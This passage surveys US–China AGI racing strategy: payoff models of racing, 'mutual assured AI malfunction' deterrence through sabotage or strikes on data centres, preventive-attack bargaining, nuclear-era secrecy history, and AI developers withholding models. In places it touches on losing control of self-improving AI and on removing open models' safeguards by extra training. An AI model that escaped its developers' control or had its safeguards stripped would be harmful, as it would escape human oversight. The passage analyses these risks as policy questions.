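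Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's eventual goal was superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years. Chinese executives have investors and recruits to impress, but so do American executives, and it would be odd to take only the Americans' statements seriously.

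The best evidence of what the Chinese government expects may be that it has discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips, which would make little sense if it thought AGI would settle the balance of power by 2028. By the same test, the United States is not racing single-mindedly either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling chips to China, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

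A secret Chinese project is possible. It would need huge amounts of electricity and many of the country's best chips and researchers, which would be hard to hide for long, but outsiders might notice it only after it had made a good deal of progress. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cited by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from lighter regulation. DARPA made similar use of the Japanese threat in 1983. But a threat can be real even when it serves the interests of those who promote it, and China could start racing because it believes what Americans say about the race.

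### The case for racing and the replies

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the argument for racing before they criticize it. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, that it matters enormously who that is, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Supporters of racing add that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so every year of delay would postpone these benefits. They also argue that slowing down would do little for safety, because researchers need advanced systems to study and may need AI's help to make later systems safe.

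Aschenbrenner thought that a country well ahead of its rivals could "cash in" part of its lead by pausing to make its systems safe, and could then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. This is the most attractive version of the argument because it would let a country win the race and still be cautious.

But China's models are only an estimated six or seven months behind America's, so the United States could pause for about half a year before losing its lead. It might have less time than that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot yet stop a determined government from stealing their models, and a government that stole them would catch up in a day. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Washington would use its lead to improve safety, arguing that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want.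 They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

A small lead may not bring a decisive advantage. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29. Supporters can reply that self-improving AI would turn a short lead into a long one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible, but think such rapid progress would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would win.

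Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of progress, researchers will have half as long to study each model before a more powerful one replaces it. AI could do some of the research, but countries in a race would be tempted to use it to build better AI instead. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose most of their value, because a country that fears falling behind is unlikely to stop when a model fails them. Some dangers would remain even if every AI did exactly what its developers intended. For example, someone could use AI to seize power. Racing leaves legislatures and treaty negotiators less time to address such dangers, because they cannot speed up their work to match AI progress.

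Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express these arguments as payoffs. In the pro-racing view, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They cut the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a decisive advantage is doubtful, and the payoff for a joint race to 1, because it is so dangerous. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. In their table, however, racing still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0).

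They say that only the order of the numbers matters, and they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Their case therefore depends on whether restraint would make the rival less likely to race. Suppose their numbers are taken literally, and there is an 80% chance that China will race if the United States does and a 30% chance if it does not. The expected payoff to the United States is then 1.4 from racing and 2.1 from holding back. If the chance is 60% either way, the payoffs are 1.8 from racing and 1.2 from holding back. With these numbers, restraint is better if it reduces the chance that China races to less than two-thirds of what it would be if the United States raced.

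Nobody knows whether China would hold back if the United States did. China was trying to catch up in AI and chips long before anyone in Washington proposed a Manhattan Project, so its companies would probably keep trying. But its government has not yet organised them into a national project to build AGI, and an American project would give it a strong reason to do so. The commission's proposal therefore looks riskier if China is not already racing to build AGI.

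Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country that finds a way to keep advanced AI under control could share the method with its rivals, even without trusting them. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have harmed Americans too. But unlike a lock on a bomb, a better way to control a model can also make it more useful. The United States would have to decide which methods it could share without helping China to build AGI faster.

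## Threats to sabotage or attack a rival's AGI project

A country that fears losing the race to AGI can speed up or try to stop the leader, for example by using export controls to withhold chips. Some strategists expect governments to go further and hack, sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres before the rival builds a superintelligence. Three of them think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace.

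### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They named it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

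If the United States tried to build a superintelligence alone, China would be at its mercy if the project succeeded and in danger along with everyone else if the United States lost control of the system. China therefore has a reason to disable the project either way, and the United States has the same reason to disable a Chinese one. If both governments understand this, neither should try to build a superintelligence alone.

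A state could start by spying on a rival's AGI project, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly hack a data centre or its power supply, and finally fire missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues consider mutual threats of such attacks the default situation, because states need no treaty to threaten each other, but they deny that they are recommending an attack. To keep the situation stable, they want governments to accept inspections, build data centres far from cities, and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

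Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a game where deterrence fails and each sabotages the other. To illustrate the structure of his basic game, suppose each country gets 4 if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do, while a country that sabotages alone gets 5 and its victim gets 1. Each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and get 2 instead of 4. Root finds that repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and the prospect of "wonder weapons" all make matters worse. When he adds the growing risks of misuse and loss of control, which threaten both countries, they may cooperate to stop AGI from spreading.

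### What the threat requires

A state that wants to deter a project has to know it exists. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that only a few companies make advanced chips and that large data centres need a lot of visible construction and electricity. But a satellite photograph cannot show what the computers are doing, or whether a customer in another country is using them. Spies can provide some of this information. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and a Chinese citizen reportedly stole trade secrets from Google in 2024.

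It is much harder to judge how close a project is to success. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without people. But companies are automating this research gradually, so there may be no particular day when a rival should attack. Even METR's evidence from inside Anthropic could be interpreted in several ways, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually have less evidence. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also asks whether Chinese leaders would believe in superintelligence at all.

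The attacker must also be able to stop the project. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Sabotaging one training run might delay a developer by only a few weeks, because the developer can restart from a saved copy. Attacks on chip factories would do more lasting damage, but would also hurt countries outside the race. Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck might be able to block the attack.

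Finally, the attack must not start a larger war. Secret sabotage is the least likely to do so, but it is a poor deterrent, since a company that blames a failed training run on a software bug will just try again. The target of a missile strike would know it had been attacked, but such a strike is an act of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects become resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM will depend entirely on missiles and become dangerously unstable.

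Mazarr thinks comparing MAIM to Cold War deterrence is wrong because MAIM reverses the logic. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could still retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless. MAIM requires both sides to always be ready to strike first.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to such criticism by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. It argues that governments will make these threats anyway, so it is better to make them predictable. This is a reasonable answer to people who think MAIM is too dangerous to adopt as a policy, but a weaker one to people who think the threats would not work, because a government that badly wants to stop a project may still be unable to find or destroy it.

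### Why a state might attack instead of bargaining

Wars are wasteful, so two countries should usually prefer a deal that reflects who would probably win. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational governments still fight. They may disagree about their chances because each side hides its weaknesses and bluffs about its strength. Or they may face a commitment problem, because one side will soon be strong enough to break any deal. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that an expected shift in power can lead to war even if both sides know everything about each other. Patell and Guest (2026) call this result canonical in *Demonstrating Restraint*.

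Suppose two states compete over something worth 1 a year, such as influence over a region. Each values next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's (the discount factor), so the whole stake is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. One state is behind in AI. If it fights now, it can permanently secure 0.4 of the stake, net of the costs of war, for a total value of 4. If it waits and AGI shifts power to its rival, it gets nothing from next year on.

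The rival wants to prevent the attack, so it offers the whole stake for this year, worth 1. It cannot credibly offer anything later, because once it has AGI it will have no reason to keep its promise. Let q be the probability that AGI shifts power. If it does not, the state that is behind will have the same position next year as it has now, worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most

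1 + 3.6(1 − q) = 4.6 − 3.6q.

This is less than 4 if q is above one in six, so a state could have reason to attack even if it thought AGI would probably change nothing.

That conclusion assumes that an attack always works and the project never recovers. The table relaxes this assumption and adds the risk of nuclear retaliation. The state gets nothing if its attack fails, and it loses 50, five times the value of the whole stake, if the rival retaliates with nuclear weapons.

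| Attack | Value of attacking | Attack pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to work, no retaliation | 4 | 0.17 |
| 75% chance of working | 3 | 0.44 |
| 50% chance of working | 2 | 0.72 |
| 25% chance of working | 1 | Never |
| Certain to work, 2% chance of nuclear retaliation | 3 | 0.44 |
| Certain to work, 5% chance of nuclear retaliation | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Certain to work, 6% chance of nuclear retaliation | 1 | Never |

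A small risk of retaliation is enough to rule out an otherwise attractive attack on a nuclear power. An attack on hundreds of data centres would also be far from certain to work, which lowers its value further.

The example also assumes that the rival has no irreversible concession to offer. If it could, say, hand over working copies of its models, there might be a deal that both sides prefer to war. Watching the rival closely also gives a state less reason to strike early, because it lowers q, the chance that power shifts before the state gets another opportunity to attack.

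Poor intelligence makes the low threshold in the first row more dangerous. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is about to reach AGI, and that a state's spies would raise the alarm 90% of the time if the rival were about to succeed and 20% of the time if it were not. The probability that an alarm is correct is then 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.19), or about 19%. About four out of five alarms would be false, but 19% is above the threshold of one in six, so a state that expected an easy success would attack. This is the kind of "hair-trigger balance" that Mazarr and two colleagues fear.

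*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies the same logic to proposals for a national AGI project. If superintelligence would give the winner the decisive advantage that supporters of racing expect, and governments put survival first, China would have a strong reason to attack before America won. Someone who doubts that China would attack may also have to doubt that the advantage would be that large, although fear of nuclear retaliation could also hold China back.

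### When states have attacked nuclear programmes

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines variables that affect the pressure to attack and applies them to three scenarios. The variables include how likely and how large the expected shift in power is, what the rival can offer to prevent an attack, how much the attacker would lose by attacking, and how likely the attack is to succeed. The paper concludes that war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

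The bargaining example helps explain the second finding. Suppose a state that already has AGI could secure 0.9 of the stake by fighting now, but its share would fall to 0.5 if its rival caught up. It stands to lose 0.4, as much as the state in the earlier example. But the rival can offer it very little, because it already has nearly everything, so attacking is worthwhile if the chance of the rival catching up is above about one in 36. A 1% chance of the same nuclear retaliation would raise the threshold to one in six. The state with the monopoly also knows that AGI works, which a state trying to prevent a monopoly can only guess.

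Past decisions about nuclear programmes give a rough test.

| Programme | What its opponents did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–1949 | The United States, then the only nuclear power, did not attack | The first Soviet test, in 1949 |
| China, 1963–1964 | The United States considered a strike and decided against it | The first Chinese test, in October 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Iraq pursued a bomb in secret until the 1991 Gulf War |
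| North Korea, 1994 | The United States considered bombing the Yongbyon site, then negotiated | The first North Korean test, in 2006 |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor and kept quiet about it | Syria did not retaliate |
| Iran, around 2010 | The Stuxnet computer worm, probably an American and Israeli creation, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them and expanded its programme |
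| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed several nuclear sites | Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar |

The attackers chose opponents that had no nuclear weapons and, in Iraq and Syria, only one important building to hit. The United States left alone two large countries that it could not have disarmed easily, and it spared North Korea largely because the North could have shelled Seoul. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that war between great powers over AGI is unlikely. A strike on American or Chinese data centres would be more like attacking the Soviet Union than Syria.

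The record is less clear on whether states attack to keep a nuclear monopoly. Israel, which has never admitted to having nuclear weapons, has attacked to remain the only country in its region with them. But the United States let its monopoly lapse. According to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war in the late 1940s and early 1950s, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower balked at the number of deaths it would cause. Attacks to stop a rival from getting the first bomb are rarer still. In 1943 Norwegian commandos sabotaged a heavy-water plant that the Allies thought would help Germany build a bomb, but the Allies and Germany were already at war.

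Sabotage also delayed nuclear programmes less than its planners might have hoped. Stuxnet is probably the closest precedent for MAIM, since it secretly damaged machines without starting a war, but Iran did not give up its nuclear programme. Iraq seems to have tried harder to build a bomb after Israel destroyed its reactor. A country that lost an AI data centre might respond similarly, by moving its research underground and taking less care over safety.

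When American leaders first considered attacking the Soviet nuclear programme, they had already seen nuclear weapons destroy two cities. Nobody has seen what AGI can do, so leaders' beliefs matter even more in this case. The newsletter Import AI infers from Burdette and Demelash's work that if the risk of attack is highest when leaders believe AI will be powerful, experts who persuade governments to take AGI seriously may also make war more likely.

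### Whether AGI would cancel nuclear deterrence

The state in the example expects to get nothing once its rival has AGI. Fearon thinks this is implausible for a country with nuclear weapons. He argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to make such a country safe to invade.

To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not protect the attacker from retaliation, because the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently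 in part because it worries about American missile defences.

To succeed, a first strike would also have to destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear arsenal. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an 80,000 Hours interview, gives the example of a strike that destroys 95% of the arsenal. China has roughly 600 warheads, so about 30 would survive, enough to destroy many American cities.

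Economic growth would not help a country much against a nuclear-armed rival. The United States cannot safely overthrow North Korea's government, even though North Korea's economy is tiny, and becoming ten times richer would not change that. Fearon compares a conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker.

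Pimpale (2026) disagrees. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, he argues that a large enough lead in AI could let one country disarm another. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* he says the necessary technologies are already known but too expensive. They include large networks of surveillance satellites, missile interceptors in space and more accurate weapons. AI could make them affordable by automating most of the research and engineering. He thinks only the United States and China could plausibly do this.

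Pimpale's scenario needs rockets, factories and thousands of satellites as well as software. Other countries would see much of the construction and could respond by building more decoys or hiding more warheads. Fearon's argument therefore seems stronger for the first months after AGI arrives than for the following decade. But the satellites could provoke an attack if a rival expected to lose its nuclear deterrent once they were all in orbit.

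If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons make a preventive attack less attractive because the attacker risks retaliation and because a nuclear-armed country has less to fear from falling behind. In the example, if a nuclear-armed country could count on keeping at least a third of the stake after its rival had AGI, attacking would not be worthwhile, even if AGI were certain and the attack were sure to succeed. However, the country's leaders would have to believe they could keep that share.

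### A long uncertain period or a fast race

Kreps fears a long period of uncertainty before AGI more than a fast race. She relies on the political scientist Robert Jervis's security dilemma, in which one country arms to protect itself and its neighbour, unable to tell whether the arms are for defence or attack, assumes the worst. Her main historical evidence is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union, unsure of each other's strength and intentions, went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which is long enough for similar mistakes.

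She proposes shortening this period and making progress easier to observe. Governments could track how much computing power and electricity their rivals use and compare published test results. She also hopes AGI itself would help leaders misread each other less often by simulating how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. She concedes that a country that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that keeps quiet.

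Brundage argues that rapid progress would leave no time to make rivalry safe. During the Cold War, the superpowers needed years of talks and military planning to reach a fairly stable balance. In AI, the balance could change within weeks or months, and a government that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel forced to strike first on incomplete information. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene. In 2025 he predicted that AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, there will be little time for the long period of uncertainty that Kreps describes.

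Suppose the yearly risk of war during the uncertain period is 2%. Over twenty years, the total risk is about 33%. If a faster race brings AGI in three years and the yearly risk stays the same, the total is about 6%. But if the faster race raises the yearly risk to 15%, the total is 39%. In this example, the faster race is safer only if the yearly risk stays below about 13%.

The bargaining example gives Brundage some support. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next twenty years, the chance that it arrives in the first year is 5%, well below the one in six at which an attack might be worthwhile. If the period is three years, the chance is 33%. Kreps's best reply is that leaders who cannot see their rivals' progress may believe the chance is 33% when it is 5%. Her case therefore depends more on whether leaders can see that progress than on how fast AGI arrives.

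Brundage wants the leading countries to agree on minimum safety and security standards, check that everyone follows them, and punish those who do not. In extreme cases, he would accept a group of countries threatening military action. This resembles MAIM, but governments would know in advance which rule the threat enforced, so they would not have to guess which advance in AI might provoke an attack.

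### Ways to make an attack less likely

Karl Mueller's chapter in the same volume sorts the ways to prevent attacks into three groups: protecting AI projects, threatening retaliation and reassuring rivals. Retaliation is difficult to threaten when an attack may be secret, because the victim has to prove who did it. Mueller also notes that China might not want to attack, because bombing American laboratories would destroy research it hoped to steal. It could let American companies solve the hard problems, then take the results and put them to use faster.

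In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour a protective strategy, in which a country would make its AI industry hard to cripple and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons so that it could survive whatever happened on the way to AGI. It would not try to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's similar proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", adds a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects.

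Protection does not depend on a rival's promises. Some of it, such as dispersing data centres and keeping spare capacity, would also help in a flood or a power cut. But a country has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Protection also conflicts with MAIM, which keeps the peace only while AI projects remain vulnerable. If the United States followed the Rideout strategy and China relied on MAIM, China might see every new protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.

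Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Such a promise is hard to make credible because any penalty for breaking it may look trivial beside the gains from world dominance, and the leaders who made it may be replaced or change their minds. Patell and Guest suggest starting with public commitments, rules in AI models that protect other countries' sovereignty, and limits on who in government can use the most powerful systems. They also discuss more speculative measures that would make domination physically difficult.

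Such rules would convince few people in Beijing if the American government could remove them at will. The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic gives Chinese officials a recent reason for doubt. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them.

Patell and Guest reply that partial reassurance can be enough. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI could give any country overwhelming power and, if it could, a 50% chance that the United States would gain that power. If they are sure that Washington would use it against them, the danger is 25%, above the one-in-six threshold for attacking in the example. If they come to see only a 50% chance that Washington would use it against them, the danger falls to 12.5%, and attacking is no longer worthwhile.

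The best policy may change as AGI approaches. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides the contest into four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it. CNAS warns that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can tell that it has arrived.

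An attack to prevent a monopoly would come in the second phase, and an attack to preserve one in the third. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the third phase is more dangerous. Protection and reassurance take years to establish, so governments would need to start in the first phase, when the danger still seems remote. CNAS thinks a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power, and might sometimes fail, so the third phase might be less decisive than either side fears.

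CNAS recommends talks with China that cover AGI. It also recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Such planning could show American officials how badly an attack might go. But if China learned of the plans, it would have less reason to believe an American promise of restraint.

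## Secrecy about research and models

A government can attack or overtake a rival's AI project only if it knows something about the project, so developers have a reason to keep their research secret. Physicists faced the same choice about secrecy in 1939, when a few realised that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb possible and tried to persuade their colleagues to stop publishing.

### Szilard's campaign against publication

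Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to England, had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron makes one atom release two neutrons, and each of these does the same to another atom, 80 rounds are enough to reach a million billion billion atoms. Szilard did not know which element would sustain such a reaction, but he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. *New report* (2015), a summary of research on Szilard by the AI safety institute MIRI, concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military.

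In December 1938 chemists in Germany discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep further work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a bomb because it was unlikely, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a bomb would work and taking precautions.

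By March 1939, experiments by Szilard and his friends showed that each fission released about two neutrons, barely enough for a chain reaction. They proposed that journals record when each paper arrived, so that scientists would still get credit, but postpone printing it. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did Niels Bohr, though he doubted that the plan would work.

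The French team under Frédéric Joliot refused to keep its research secret. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, attributes this to one letter that an American journal had already printed. Weart, who used the French team's papers, finds more reasons. The French doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed by two refugees, needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, and expected the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway.

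On 22 April *Nature* published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, though the true figure is about 2.5. German scientists wrote to their government about uranium, and within a week officials in Berlin had held a secret meeting on fission. The secrecy plan had failed because one group refused to join, but it might not have held for long even if every group had agreed. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that once they knew about fission, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another.

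### What the withheld papers protected

Secrecy worked better in 1940. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that graphite absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, eventually asked him to keep the result secret.

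Later that year German scientists measured the same quantity, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen found in heavy water, but never obtained enough. This is why the Norwegian heavy-water plant that commandos sabotaged in 1943 mattered so much to them. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

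Germany had other problems, though. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that the physicist Werner Heisenberg was unclear about how much uranium a bomb would need, and requested very little money when the armaments minister asked what he needed. The secrecy also misled America's British allies, whose reactor scientists followed French refugees in favouring deuterium and considered carbon an unlikely choice.

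Physicists also had to recognise a dangerous result before they could withhold it. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that was suitable for bombs. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that process because they had not seen its connection with fission. After protests, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journals to send fission papers to a committee of physicists. The committee cleared harmless papers, circulated the others privately and promised their authors later publication with the original dates. Within weeks it controlled everything American journals printed about fission, without a government order.

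### What the silence gave away

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, found that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union do the same, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts. Flerov had good reason to notice, because American physicists had not responded to his discovery that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. A blog post by the bookseller Ptak quotes a Soviet colleague who said that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb.

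How much Flerov should have inferred from the missing articles depends on how likely they were to be missing without a bomb project. If he had thought there was a 20% chance of a project, which would certainly have stopped publication, and a 25% chance that the war would have stopped it even without a project, the missing articles should have raised his estimate of the chance of a project to 50%.

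Stalin had better evidence from spies. In October 1941 an agent in London sent Moscow the MAUD report, in which British physicists concluded that a bomb was feasible. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap, and nobody acted on the report. Holloway connects Stalin's order for a uranium project in September 1942 with later intelligence about German work, and does not mention Flerov's letter. *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* (1944) reports that Soviet agents supplied important data on the American project in 1942 and 1943. The graphite figure stayed hidden from Germany, but secrecy did not stop Soviet spies from learning about British and American work.

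The Soviet project nevertheless remained small until August 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone that the weapon worked. That autumn, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the American project tried to work out its technical details for themselves. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes them as sympathetic to the argument that further secrecy would gain little time and badly slow American science.

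### What AI developers have withheld

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduates of Brown University had built and published their own copy. The nine-month delay did little harm and gave researchers time to study the risks, but it could not have lasted much longer.

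OpenAI's reasons for secrecy had changed by March 2023, when it released GPT-4. Anyone could pay to use the model, but OpenAI's technical report left out its size, design, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, and that safety would become more important later.

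In April 2026 Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and organisations, many of which maintain widely used software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. This gave them time to repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The restriction also benefited Anthropic commercially, whether or not Anthropic intended this, by making it harder for competitors to train their own models on Mythos's answers.

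OpenAI has withheld a mathematics model while publishing what it produces. In September 2026, it claimed that the model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October, it published 722 of the model's papers, many with proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians can judge these proofs without using the model, but they cannot see how much computing power each one took or how often the model failed. Competitors now know that such results are possible, but not how to produce them.

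National security is most clearly the motive when a developer sells a model widely but excludes particular countries. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, partly because Chinese law could force them to share data with the government. A developer worried mainly about safety would hide information that would help attackers but publish its methods for controlling AI, while one worried mainly about competitors would also hide harmless ways to train models more cheaply. In practice, keeping a piece of information secret often serves all three purposes, and the developer can choose which one to give as its reason.

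### Developers who publish their models

DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage when technology changes quickly, and that publishing helps it attract talented people. Releasing a model also suits a company short of chips, because customers can run the model on their own computers.

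Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in 2024 that America's rivals would steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mostly keep them from smaller companies and universities. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published as it approached superintelligence.

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it cannot withdraw the copies if someone finds a dangerous use, and users can remove the model's safeguards with a little extra training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that safety practices differ greatly between developers and countries, and that no common standard exists for deciding when to publish an advanced model. It proposes several levels of access, chosen through a rigorous assessment of each model's risks.

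Open models limit what any one company can achieve by withholding its own. If Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and publish what they build, a restriction like the one on Mythos delays widespread access by about that long. The delay can still be worthwhile if software companies use it to fix flaws, but it would do little about a danger that takes ten years to address.

### The gap between internal and public models

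When a developer withholds a model from the public, its own staff can still use it. Outsiders who judge AI by public models may then write policies for capabilities the developer surpassed months earlier. Even the specialists at the AI Futures Project greatly underestimated the speed-up at Anthropic until METR looked inside the company.

A developer can also increase its lead by withholding a model. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. At that rate, a developer makes about ten months of ordinary progress in six months. If a competitor using public AI tools moves 1.3 times as fast as normal, it makes about eight months of progress in the same period, and the developer's lead grows by over two months every half-year.

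No one seems to regularly measure the gap between developing a model and releasing it across the industry, but individual cases suggest that it is usually months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, the month before Anthropic announced it, and most customers could not use it even then. OpenAI had kept its mathematics model private for at least a month when it published the 722 papers. The GPT-4 case is old, and the other two give only minimum figures.

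The gap between a developer's internal models and its public ones matters more when progress is faster. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a model four months ahead can do tasks twice as long as the public ones can, but if it doubles every two months, the same lead means tasks four times as long. Developers usually have a reason to keep the gap short, because customers do not pay for a model they cannot use. This reason becomes weaker if using the model for research is worth more to the developer than selling access to it.

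### Bostrom on what to disclose

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether AI developers should be more open. He thought they probably should in the short run, since sharing research spreads useful technology. But he worried about the last stage before superintelligence. If developers all have the same algorithms, he argued, they will differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the lead.

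A leading developer might need six months to install and test controls on a finished system. With a nine-month lead, it could do this and still be first. If publishing its methods had cut its lead to three months, it would have to choose between the controls and the lead. It would face the same choice if the controls made its AI slower or less capable. The more competitors are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without the controls.

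Openness also has advantages for safety. Bostrom suggests that outside critics could help more with safety than with performance, because developers get less feedback on safety and can more easily fool themselves about it. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI. Bostrom's conclusions therefore vary with the kind of information.

| What a developer discloses | Bostrom's assessment |
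|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | Useful while advanced AI is far off, but dangerous near the end of a race |
| Methods for controlling AI | Good, if they reveal little else |
| Current abilities and forecasts | Helps society prepare, but may intensify the race and make a government takeover more likely |
| Goals and governance | Generally good, because rivals that expect to share the benefits have less reason to hurry |

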